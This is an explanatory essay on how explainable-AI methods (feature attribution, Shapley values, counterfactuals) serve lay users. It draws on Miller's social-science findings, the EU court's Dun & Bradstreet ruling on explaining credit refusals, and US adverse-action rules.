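# Explaining AI to everyday users, and why statistics about the model are not enough

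## Statistics about a model and answers to a person's question

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers first worked on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s for expert systems, which reasoned from hand-written rules, and returned to it in the 2010s as machine learning spread. Most of the methods they have built since then describe the model by showing which inputs or internal parts pushed an output one way or the other, and by how much. Everyday users, who use or are affected by an AI system but have no training in machine learning, usually have a narrower question.

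Take a phone that suggests an umbrella on a sunny morning. The owner looks at the sky and wonders why. Suppose that the app behind the message computes a score from five inputs and sends the message whenever the score passes 0.5. Its average score over all mornings is 0.10, and this morning's score is 0.58. One account of the difference is a list of input weights (the numbers are invented):

| Input | Contribution to the score |
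|---|---|
| Forecast for the afternoon: rain | +0.41 |
| Calendar: lunch outdoors | +0.18 |
| Month: November | +0.06 |
| Sky at the moment: clear | −0.12 |
| Owner dismissed the last two messages | −0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.48, exactly the gap between the average and this morning's score. The other account is a single sentence, "Rain is forecast for this afternoon."

The table is a statistical explanation, which accounts for an output as numerical contributions from inputs or internal components. The sentence answers a contrastive question, "why this rather than that?", in which the asker often leaves "that" unsaid. The owner, standing in the sun, wants to know why the phone showed a message about umbrellas rather than nothing, not why the score was 0.58. The wet forecast answers that question. The same fact can also be given as a counterfactual explanation, which states what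 change in the input would have changed the outcome. If the forecast had been average instead of wet, the score would have been 0.17, assuming the inputs simply add up, and no message would have appeared.

### Two kinds of statistical explanation

Methods for producing statistical explanations fall into two families that people often confuse, because the word "interpretability" covers both.

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it pushed the output up or down, as in the umbrella table. Some attribution methods remove or alter an input and record how far the output moves. Others compute the slope of the output with respect to each input, or fit a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. The Shapley value, a widely used attribution, averages an input's effect over all orders in which inputs could be added. Not all of these methods need access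 to the network, but the result is always a statement about inputs.

Mechanistic methods study the model internals, which are the weights, activations and intermediate computations that turn a model's input into its output. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into a large number of features that a researcher can try to name, and circuit tracing follows a computation from one component to the next. Applied to the umbrella app, such work might find a unit in the second layer that becomes active when a clear morning comes before a wet afternoon, and that feeds the final score. This would show how the forecast affected the score, where attribution would have shown only that it mattered, but the explanation would refer to parts that have no everyday name.

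Both families mainly serve people who build and check models. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the audience for explanations into developers, validators (such as auditors), operators who work with a model's output (such as doctors), and subjects who are affected by the result (such as patients and customers). It matches gradient-based attribution and imitation models with developers and validators, and circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders with developers alone. Counterfactuals are the only method it recommends for subjects. This is a proposal about which methods suit each audience, not data on who uses them, but the umbrella table helps show the reasoning. If it had contained a contribution of +0.30 from the phone's battery level, the developer would have found a bug, while the owner would have learned nothing useful.

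Problems arise when developers give other people the explanation tools they use themselves. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes applied projects in which engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have made the model's reasoning clear. The road-safety managers or clinicians who receive the list ask why variable X seems to matter more than variable Y, what would happen to the prediction if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data. The ranking answers none of these questions, and they can end up dismissing a technically sound model as a black box.

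### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 social science publications to find out what people expect of an explanation. He complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, even though the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay person. He focused on everyday explanations, which account for a particular event or decision, and drew four findings from the literature.

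People's explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls the thing that did not happen the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than open the window" or "rather than let Michael do it". "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the asker expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. According to Lipton, a good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

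The rule applies to feature attribution. Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts pictures into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. In its simple model of the animals, flies and beetles both have six legs, but flies have five eyes and beetles have two. A person who asks why a picture was labeled "fly" rather than "beetle" needs to hear about the eyes, not the legs. An attribution measured against the average of all four animals would still treat the legs as relevant, because having six legs rules out a spider. A developer can fix this by measuring against beetles only, but must first know that the person was thinking of beetles. Some questions may not involve an alternative. Miller cites the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, and that answering these requires an unbroken chain of causes.

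People also select among causes when they explain an event. Faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere were both necessary for the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986, but people cite only the seals as the explanation, because faulty seals are abnormal and oxygen is present at every launch. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested this preference with a story about a Mr Jones who dies in a car crash. The story was only a few paragraphs long, but a later analysis counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in it. Some participants read that Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, others that he had left work early. Asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only", each group tended to undo the unusual event in its own version. Participants who took the side of the other driver's family more often undid something that driver had done. What counts as the cause therefore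 depends partly on who is asking, so it can't be calculated from the model alone.

The third finding, which Miller puts as "probabilities probably don't matter", is that people want causes, and that citing a statistical relationship works badly as a substitute. He still accepts that an explanation should be true or at least likely. He borrows an example in which someone draws a ball from a bag that holds only red balls and asks why it is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is true but unhelpful, because it does not explain how this ball came to be red. "Someone painted it" would explain that. The same generalisation is a good answer to a different question, why the draw produced a red ball. Miller adds his own example of a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam. Telling her that most students got around 50% will not satisfy her. Explaining why most of them did would be better,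 and explaining why she did would be best.

A true generalisation can thus leave a "why" question unanswered, because it covers the asker's case along with all the others without explaining what produced this one. Telling the phone's owner that "people with your habits usually take an umbrella on days like this" has the same problem, however accurate the figures behind it.

An explanation is part of a conversation, so it should be truthful and relevant, and give as much information as the listener needs and no more. In one experiment that Miller reports, participants read a police file on George, who was charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some partners supposedly already knew about George's character, and others about the circumstances of the fight. Participants chose the cause they believed their partner didn't know about. Similarly, a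 phone owner who has already seen the forecast needs an explanation that adds something new, perhaps that the rain will now arrive at noon instead of in the evening.

Irrelevant details can also weaken the effect of a relevant one. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the experimenters added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases, as though people relied less on the hours he studied. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared when participants knew that someone had picked the details at random. People assume that a speaker tells them things for a reason. By analogy, showing four minor weights on a phone screen may lead users to discount the one that matters.

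### The case for statistics, and against the short answer

Miller's third finding concerns what satisfies people. Whether statistics can really explain an event is a separate question, and several philosophers have said they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes the two classic attempts to show how. Carl Hempel held in 1965 that we explain a single event by showing that it was to be expected. If penicillin cures most streptococcus infections, and Jones took it for one and recovered, then the high probability of recovery explains why he recovered. An improbable recovery cannot be explained this way.

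Wesley Salmon dropped the demand for high probability and asked only for factors that make a difference. Within a population A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A),

that is, if knowing C changes the probability of B. To explain Jones's quick recovery, one states how likely quick recovery is among all patients with the infection, divides the patients into groups with different chances until no further relevant division remains, and says which group Jones belongs to. In Salmon's example there are two groups: treated patients whose strain does not resist penicillin, and everybody else. The umbrella table has much the same shape, an average followed by the factors that move this case away from it.

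Salmon accepted the odd consequence that the same facts explain why a treated patient recovers quickly and, if he doesn't, why he doesn't. An answer that fits both outcomes tells almost nothing to someone who asks "why this rather than that?" A more damaging objection is that statistics don't determine causes. If B causes both A and C, the probabilities can be the same as when A causes B and B causes C. By 1984 Salmon had given up the purely statistical account and was tracing physical processes instead.

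Other philosophers have since defended a narrower role for statistical explanation. The students with the lowest marks on one exam tend not to have the lowest marks on the next, and the standard explanation is regression toward the mean. Part of any extreme result is luck, and luck does not usually repeat. *In Defense of Really Statistical Explanations* (Lange, 2022) maintains that such explanations are genuine and work without describing causes. *Regression explanation and statistical autonomy* (Witteveen, 2019) also defends them as a distinct kind of explanation, but disputes Lange's earlier view that a long conjunction of individual causal histories could in principle explain the same pattern. Lange restricts the claim to collective facts, so regression explains the pattern across the class but not why Miller's student got 50%. Statistics can also help explain collective facts about AI.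 If an auditor asks why an app sends twice as many warnings in one district as in another, figures over many cases may be the right answer.

Unlike the table, a short causal answer can mislead by leaving out other causes. "Rain is forecast for this afternoon" is true and names the largest contribution, but it omits that the app reads the owner's calendar, which the owner might care about more than the weather. Without the calendar entry, the umbrella score would have been 0.40 and the phone would have shown nothing.

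Kulesza and colleagues, whose study Miller summarises, gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether the stated causes were correct) and completeness (whether all the causes were included). Explanations with both qualities produced the most accurate understanding of the recommender but required more effort. Sound but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. This is some evidence against the advice to pick one or two causes. However, the participants had to work out how a recommender behaved, which most people don't want to do when they use a phone.

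Whoever selects the reasons for an explanation may also have interests. Miller notes that an explainer may want to win trust while the listener wants to understand, and that a less likely but more convincing reason may then serve the explainer better.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced its output. It is plausible if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) took this distinction from earlier work and argued that researchers often conflated the two.

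Suppose the umbrella app had ignored the forecast and sent its message because the owner had carried an umbrella on each of the last four Tuesdays. "Rain is forecast for this afternoon" would still be true and convincing, but it would be an unfaithful account of why the app sent the message. "Because it is Tuesday" would be faithful, but most owners would take it for a malfunction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer, if it accurately describes how the model got there.

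An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what drove its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and perform better as a result, although every highlight misstates what the model relied on. Better decisions by users therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Mistaking usefulness for faithfulness is dangerous in legal settings. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of its basis, may be in a worse position than a judge who has no account.

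People also cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. In an erasure test, they delete the inputs that the explanation names and check whether the output changes. In another test, they replace the model's weights with random ones. If the method still produces the same explanation, it was not describing the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) concludes from such tests that any check must be able to refute the explanation.

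The tests are imperfect. If either of two inputs would have been enough to produce the output, erasing one changes nothing, even though it may well have contributed to the output. The problem is worse with language models, which may fall back on what they learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite models that kept labelling the sentiment of a text after researchers had removed every word that expressed sentiment. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. The faithfulness of a one-sentence answer for an everyday user can also only be judged by degree.

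Fluent text makes the problem more pressing. Many language models write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the final answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that this text can read like a valid derivation yet omit factors that decided the answer. Descriptions of model internals can have the same flaw. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* discusses methods that describe a network's internal activity in plain words, such as saying that the model is "deciding to soften bad news". Such a description is easy to understand but may be wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that persuasive text of this kind can hide a model's reliance on accidental correlations.

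Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to people without expertise. A language model can restate them in ordinary words, but it may drop causes, read too much into them or invent new ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite studies in which people found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive when the answer was wrong. This encourages overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Even a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but gives no usable information, may be enough to reassure someone. An example is "We suggested an umbrella because our system found this suggestion relevant."

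### Whether, what, and when and how

Before designing an explanation for everyday users, a designer has to decide whether to give one. A message telling someone to take an umbrella needs no explanation when the sky is black. Miller expects people to need fewer explanations as they get to know a system and it surprises them less, and warns that a system that explains every decision will become a distraction.

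A designer who decides to give an explanation must also decide which question it should answer. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles, lists "why", "how", "why not", "what if", "how to" and "what else". The forecast alone can answer "why an umbrella?", but not "what if I move lunch indoors?", which requires a different computation.

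The remaining questions are when to give the explanation and in what form. Either the user or the system can trigger an explanation. The phone's owner might tap the message to see a reason, or find the reason already printed under it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish explanations given as pictures, words and numerical displays, and mention spoken output as a further option. They report that most explanations are still static, so the user can read them but cannot ask questions about them.

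## A refused phone contract: feature scores, counterfactuals and the EU court's standard

A refusal based on an automated score is more serious than an umbrella message, which can go unexplained without much harm. EU law lets the person concerned ask for an explanation of such a refusal. The leading judgment on what that explanation must contain is about a phone contract worth €10 a month.

A mobile operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract with a woman whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. The rating came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments to other businesses. CK turned to the Austrian data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about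 them, and the authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to supply it. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything it had not already told her.

Dun & Bradstreet had told CK very little. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had sent her a score and stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score showed very good credit standing, although the operator had refused her a contract costing €10 a month. On 23 October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce that ruling. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, even though it had given her no further information since the ruling. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court.

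That court had to spell out what the company must hand over, so it appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information it gave her. The Vienna court worried that, without such a check, a company could supply false information and make the right worthless. But checking whether the explanation was faithful required other people's data, and the company regarded its method as a trade secret. In February 2022 the court referred the problem to the EU's highest court.

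### What the Court required

The Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025. It started with the word "meaningful", whose sense differs between the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch text uses a word for useful, the Romanian for relevant and the Spanish for significant, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. It also considered the GDPR's general requirement for concise, intelligible information in plain language, and the purpose of the information. Under the GDPR, people can state their view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons.

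The Court derived from this a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result in the person's own case. Legal scholars had debated for years whether the GDPR contains such a right. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), some held that the GDPR's articles require only information about a system's general logic, and that an explanation is mentioned only in a non-binding recital.

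Under the judgment, a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step fails this test because it is neither concise nor intelligible. With only the formula, CK would still have had to find her own values, do the calculation and work out which term had led to the refusal. A full list of steps would have contained the answer without showing her which step mattered. The formula on the Vienna expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself, and the Court cited official guidelines under which a company need not always disclose it. A company also cannot avoid giving an explanation by saying that its system is too complicated.

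The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must also be faithful. If the operator refused CK because of one profile and Dun & Bradstreet described another, the description does not meet the standard, however clear it is. The Court held that the company must explain any difference between the favorable result it reported to CK and the result that led to the refusal.

The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use the term. The wording leaves the choice to the national court, so companies may use other forms of explanation.

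A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found that rule incompatible with the GDPR. Disclosure to an authority partly addresses the Vienna court's worry about false explanations, because an authority that sees the formula and the comparison scores can make checks that CK cannot. She can check her own data under a separate right of access.

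The judgment came more than five years after the first Austrian ruling in CK's favor, and it left the Vienna court to decide her dispute.

Some national courts have not required the reasons for the individual decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian court that required only the weights a system applies across all cases. These weights can mislead, because a model may give income half the total weight in general while credit history decides a particular application.

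### A refusal in Shapley values

An engineer who has to explain an individual score would probably start with Shapley values. SHAP, the standard software for estimating them, is used almost everywhere in the field, according to *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026). In an invented example, approval needs 60 points, the average applicant scores 70 and one applicant scores 45. The model uses her income (I), missed payments (M) and years at the same address (A). The table gives the score when only the named features have her values and the rest are average.

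| Features at her values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| I | 65 |
| M | 55 |
| A | 68 |
| I and M | 48 |
| I and A | 62 |
| M and A | 53 |
| I, M and A | 45 |

Let N be the set of all n features and v(S) the score when the features in a set S have her values. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i switches from the average to her value after the features in S have already switched. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if it contains one of them. For income, this gives

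φ(I) = 1/3 × (65 − 70) + 1/6 × (48 − 55) + 1/6 × (62 − 68) + 1/3 × (45 − 53) = −6.5.

The averaging is needed because the effect of income depends on the other features. Her income lowers her score by 5 points if it switches first and by 8 if it switches last. The same calculation gives −16 for missed payments and −2.5 for years at her address. The three values add up to −25, the difference between her score of 45 and the average applicant's 70.

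The ranking correctly puts missed payments first. But the Shapley values do not include the pass mark, so she cannot work out from them what would have got her approved. With an average income and no other change, she would have scored 53 and the lender would still have refused her. With an average payment record, she would have scored 62 and passed. If the lender had set the pass mark at 50, an average income would also have been enough, but the Shapley values would be the same.

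She can't recover these scores by adding a value back to her total, either. Adding back the 6.5 points she lost for income gives 51.5, but the model would have given her 53. The −6.5 is an average that includes hypothetical applicants with better payment records than hers. The error is small here, but it grows when features interact strongly.

The values also depend on whom the lender compares her with:

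| Comparison applicant | Their score | Income | Missed payments | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in everything | 70 | −6.5 | −16 | −2.5 |
| Her income, otherwise average | 65 | 0 | −17 | −3 |
| Her payment record, otherwise average | 55 | −7.5 | 0 | −2.5 |

Every row is a correct set of Shapley values, because the formula accepts any comparison applicant. In the last row, missed payments drop out of the explanation, although an average payment record would have got her approved. The comparison applicant serves as the foil in Miller's account. The refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approved her, so it should compare her with someone it approved, which rules out the last row.

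Even with a fixed comparison, the choice of model can change the reasons given for a decision. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that accurate models of different types attribute the same decision to different features, and that random variation in training does not account for this. A lender who picks one model for its accuracy and reports its SHAP values has not checked whether another accurate model would have given the applicant different reasons. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point out that SHAP values for complicated models can be unstable, and then reveal little about how the model behaves even for very similar applicants. An applicant who receives the values cannot tell whether they are unstable.

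### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval, which Shapley values leave out. If f is the scoring function, t the pass mark and x the refused applicant's data, then f(x) < t, and a counterfactual is another set of data x′, close to x, for which f(x′) ≥ t. For the invented applicant, one such explanation is "With an average payment record, you would have been approved." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explanations of this kind in 2017, partly as a way to meet the GDPR. Such explanations are short and easy to follow, and they reveal little of the formula, which matters to a company if the formula is a trade secret.

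One refusal usually has many counterfactuals. The applicant might also have passed with an average income and a payment record only a little better than her own, or with a very high income alone. The rule is to choose the closest counterfactual, but there is no natural way to weigh one missed payment against €1,000 of income or a year at the same address. The lender's engineers choose how to measure distance, and their choice determines which reason she receives. Most methods search only for a reasonably close counterfactual rather than the closest one, as Freiesleben, Meding and König note in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026).

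Some counterfactuals describe changes that a person can't make. Górski gives the example of telling a 55-year-old that the bank would have approved an applicant of 50 or younger. A restricted method, actionable recourse, suggests only steps that the person can take, such as canceling credit cards. But the counterfactual about age shows that the model counts age against applicants, which could help the 55-year-old in court. A lender that leaves out such statements to be helpful would also leave out evidence of discrimination. The invented applicant's case is in between, since she can't undo her missed payments but can pay on time from now on and apply again later.

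Acting on a counterfactual takes time, and other things change meanwhile. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests that she raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. She assumes, though the bank never said so, that saving more than $14,000 will not hurt her application and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earns more. She may also assume that the bank gives similar people similar advice.

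These assumptions may be right for a simple model, but they can all fail for a complicated one, because the region of approved applicants may have an irregular boundary. Günther and colleagues show this for a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. In their example, the counterfactual is a change in hours worked, and a person who goes a little beyond the suggested number is refused again. The bank's statement would be true of the exact point it describes but useless as advice. The applicant can't tell from the statement which kind of model the bank uses.

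Counterfactuals also raise a causal problem, because they change some entries in a table and leave the rest as they were, whereas a change in real life often affects several entries at once. If the invented applicant takes a better-paid job in another city, her income rises and her years at the same address fall to zero. To advise her properly, the lender would need to know how the features affect each other as well as how the model scores them.

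Günther and colleagues propose that lenders attach an "explanation card" that states the limits of their advice. In their example, which uses a German credit dataset and a single decision tree, the advice is to open a savings account and put at least 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card also states that more savings will do no harm, that the applicant's housing makes no difference, and that a new job or another dependent might change the result. Finally, it states that the advice stops working if she opens a checking account, an ordinary step that few people would expect to matter. The card makes the provider responsible for stating these limits, so the applicant doesn't have to guess them. But it is several times as long as the advice, which raises the same conflict between short and complete explanations as Kulesza's song recommender, although people have more reason to read on here.

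### Changing the data and contesting the decision

Advice about what to change assumes that the refusal was right, but an applicant may believe it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues call the first situation recourse and the second contestability, and argue that research on explanations has mostly served recourse. The EU court justified the right to an explanation mainly by the need to contest decisions, yet the one form of explanation it suggested, the counterfactual, is better suited to recourse.

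They start by defining a correct decision. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with data x repays, and τ the lender's threshold. The lender should approve the loan if p(x) > τ. In practice, the lender has only a model's estimate of p(x) and a record of the applicant's data, and either can be wrong. The applicant can challenge a decision on these grounds if it differs from the one that the true probability and the true data would support.

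Suppose a counterfactual shows that someone almost identical to the applicant would have been approved. If the two deserve the same treatment, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it could be the approval, so the applicant still can't show that the lender should reverse her refusal. The two might also deserve different treatment. For example, a lender has good reason to refuse a 17-year-old but not an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because the 17-year-old is not legally an adult.

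Feature scores have the same weakness. If they show that asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval, the model probably has a flaw. But most models have flaws, and a flaw in the model does not mean that a particular refusal was a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify other evidence that would justify a reversal by the lender's own standards. The simplest is an error in the data, such as a court record belonging to someone else with the same name. If the corrected data would have led to approval, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see the data about them and to try a limited number of alternative inputs.

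Disagreement between models is another ground for objecting to a refusal. A lender could usually have trained many models that perform equally well, and the one it uses depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as a random starting number. Suppose 35 of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 65 would refuse her. Whichever answer is right, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it uses, she can fairly say that chance played a large part in her refusal.

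She may also know facts that were not among the model's inputs. For example, if an algorithm flags a student for cheating, the student can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. These may prove that the student did not cheat, even though they do not show that the algorithm processed its inputs incorrectly.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that some legal scholars derive the right to an explanation from the right to contest. On that view, an explanation is seriously defective if it tells people how to meet a model's criteria but gives them no grounds to challenge the model.

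Górski goes further and calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply while the customer learns nothing useful. He wants lenders to justify their decisions with the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them. Judges aren't expected to explain a ruling by describing their brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert must also give reasons beyond the expert's word, and Górski expects the same of a bank that relies on a score.

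One weakness of the comparison with judges is that a bank employee can write a plausible justification for a refusal that the model based on something else entirely. The Court's insistence on what the company "actually applied" is a reason not to accept such a justification on its own. Górski's proposal works better as an addition to an account of the score than as a replacement for it.

### Duties to explain in the EU and the United States

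The GDPR is one of several laws that require companies to explain decisions like this. The table compares it with two newer EU rules and the US rule on refusals of credit. Separate EU rules cover what online platforms must disclose about their recommendations.

| Rule | Decisions covered | How the person gets an explanation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decisions based solely on automated processing | On request | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data |
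| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | On request | Logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk AI systems | On request | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit and similar steps | The lender sends a notice of the decision, normally within 30 days | Specific principal reasons, in the notice or on request |

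CK's case fell under the GDPR although the operator, not the credit agency, turned her down. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice had held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it relies heavily on it. Whether the score counts as a decision matters less under Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. That article places the duty to explain on the business that uses the system, and it also applies when an employee makes the final decision based on the system's output.

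Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it leaves credit scoring to the Consumer Credit Directive, whose provisions apply from 20 November 2026 according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). The directive also lets consumers ask for human intervention and a review of the decision. Górski finds its requirement to explain the "logic" vague. It could mean anything from a bare statement that the lender used AI to a full set of formulas. Since some of the directive's wording comes from the GDPR, the judgment in CK's case is a natural guide to interpreting it.

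The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. An amendment to the AI Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, which now start on 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte stresses in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change and that only certain duties and types of system moved. Article 86 is outside the chapter on requirements for high-risk systems, so the general date probably applies to it, which would mean the right already exists. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and a company could argue that it has no effect until the postponed rules define which systems those are.

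Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, refusing credit is a form of "adverse action". According to the official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually scored, even factors with no obvious link to credit, such as "age of automobile". The lender doesn't have to state how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". Saying only that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough, according to the regulation, which America's Credit Unions quote in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*.

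A notice to the invented applicant might therefore read "missed payments; income". This is close to the Shapley ranking without the numbers, and she still can't tell from it that an average payment record would have been enough and an average income would not. The reasons listed again depend on whom she is compared with. The CFPB lets lenders select the reasons by comparing an applicant with everyone who applied, or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The second comparison is closer to her question, but the lender may use either.

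Some phone contracts fall under these rules too. The CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* treats a utility as a creditor if it bills for a service after supplying it, although regulated telephone companies are exempt from some of the procedures.

The CFPB also published two circulars on how the duty applies to AI. The 2022 circular, which Greenberg Traurig summarized in *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their model is a black box. The 2023 circular dealt with lenders who tick a reason on the CFPB's sample form that is not their real reason. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The regulation and the official commentary remain in force, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons and forbids lenders to leave out a principal one. A lender with a black-box model therefore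 has the same duty as before but less official guidance on how to meet it. The CFPB's changes to Regulation B, which Cooley describes in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and mainly narrow the rules against discrimination.

In November 2026 the campaign group Better Markets complained that AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, ignores the risk that algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). From 1 January 2027, Colorado's own law will require banks to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). A customer who finds another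 person's debts in her file will then have a reason to demand a new decision, even if nobody has explained the model to her.

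## Decision aids: what lay people do with heat maps, feature scores and a chat assistant

A decision aid is an AI system that gives advice, which a person then decides whether to follow. The explanation comes before the decision, whereas a lender explains a refusal after making it. An explanation of the advice is useful if it helps the person accept good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers have tested whether the heat maps and feature scores that developers use help lay people do this, and the results have mostly been disappointing.

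### Guessing ages with a heat map

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas ran a randomized trial in which 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from about ten photos each. The best guessers earned double pay. People and AI models are both fairly good at this task but often disagree, so participants had reason to wonder whether the model was right. On test photos, the model's guesses were off by 5.24 years on average and were more accurate than earlier human guesses 46.9% of the time.

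The heat maps colored each photo by how much each pixel had influenced the model's estimate. Chu and colleagues computed them with integrated gradients, an attribution method that starts from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and turns it gradually into the photo x. Along the way it records how strongly the model's output F responds to each pixel. The attribution of pixel i is

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα,

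where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photo). Like Shapley values, the attributions add up to the whole difference, here between the model's estimates for the two images. Chu and colleagues then dropped the plus and minus signs before coloring the map. A participant could therefore see that the lines around someone's eyes mattered, but not whether they had made the estimate higher or lower.

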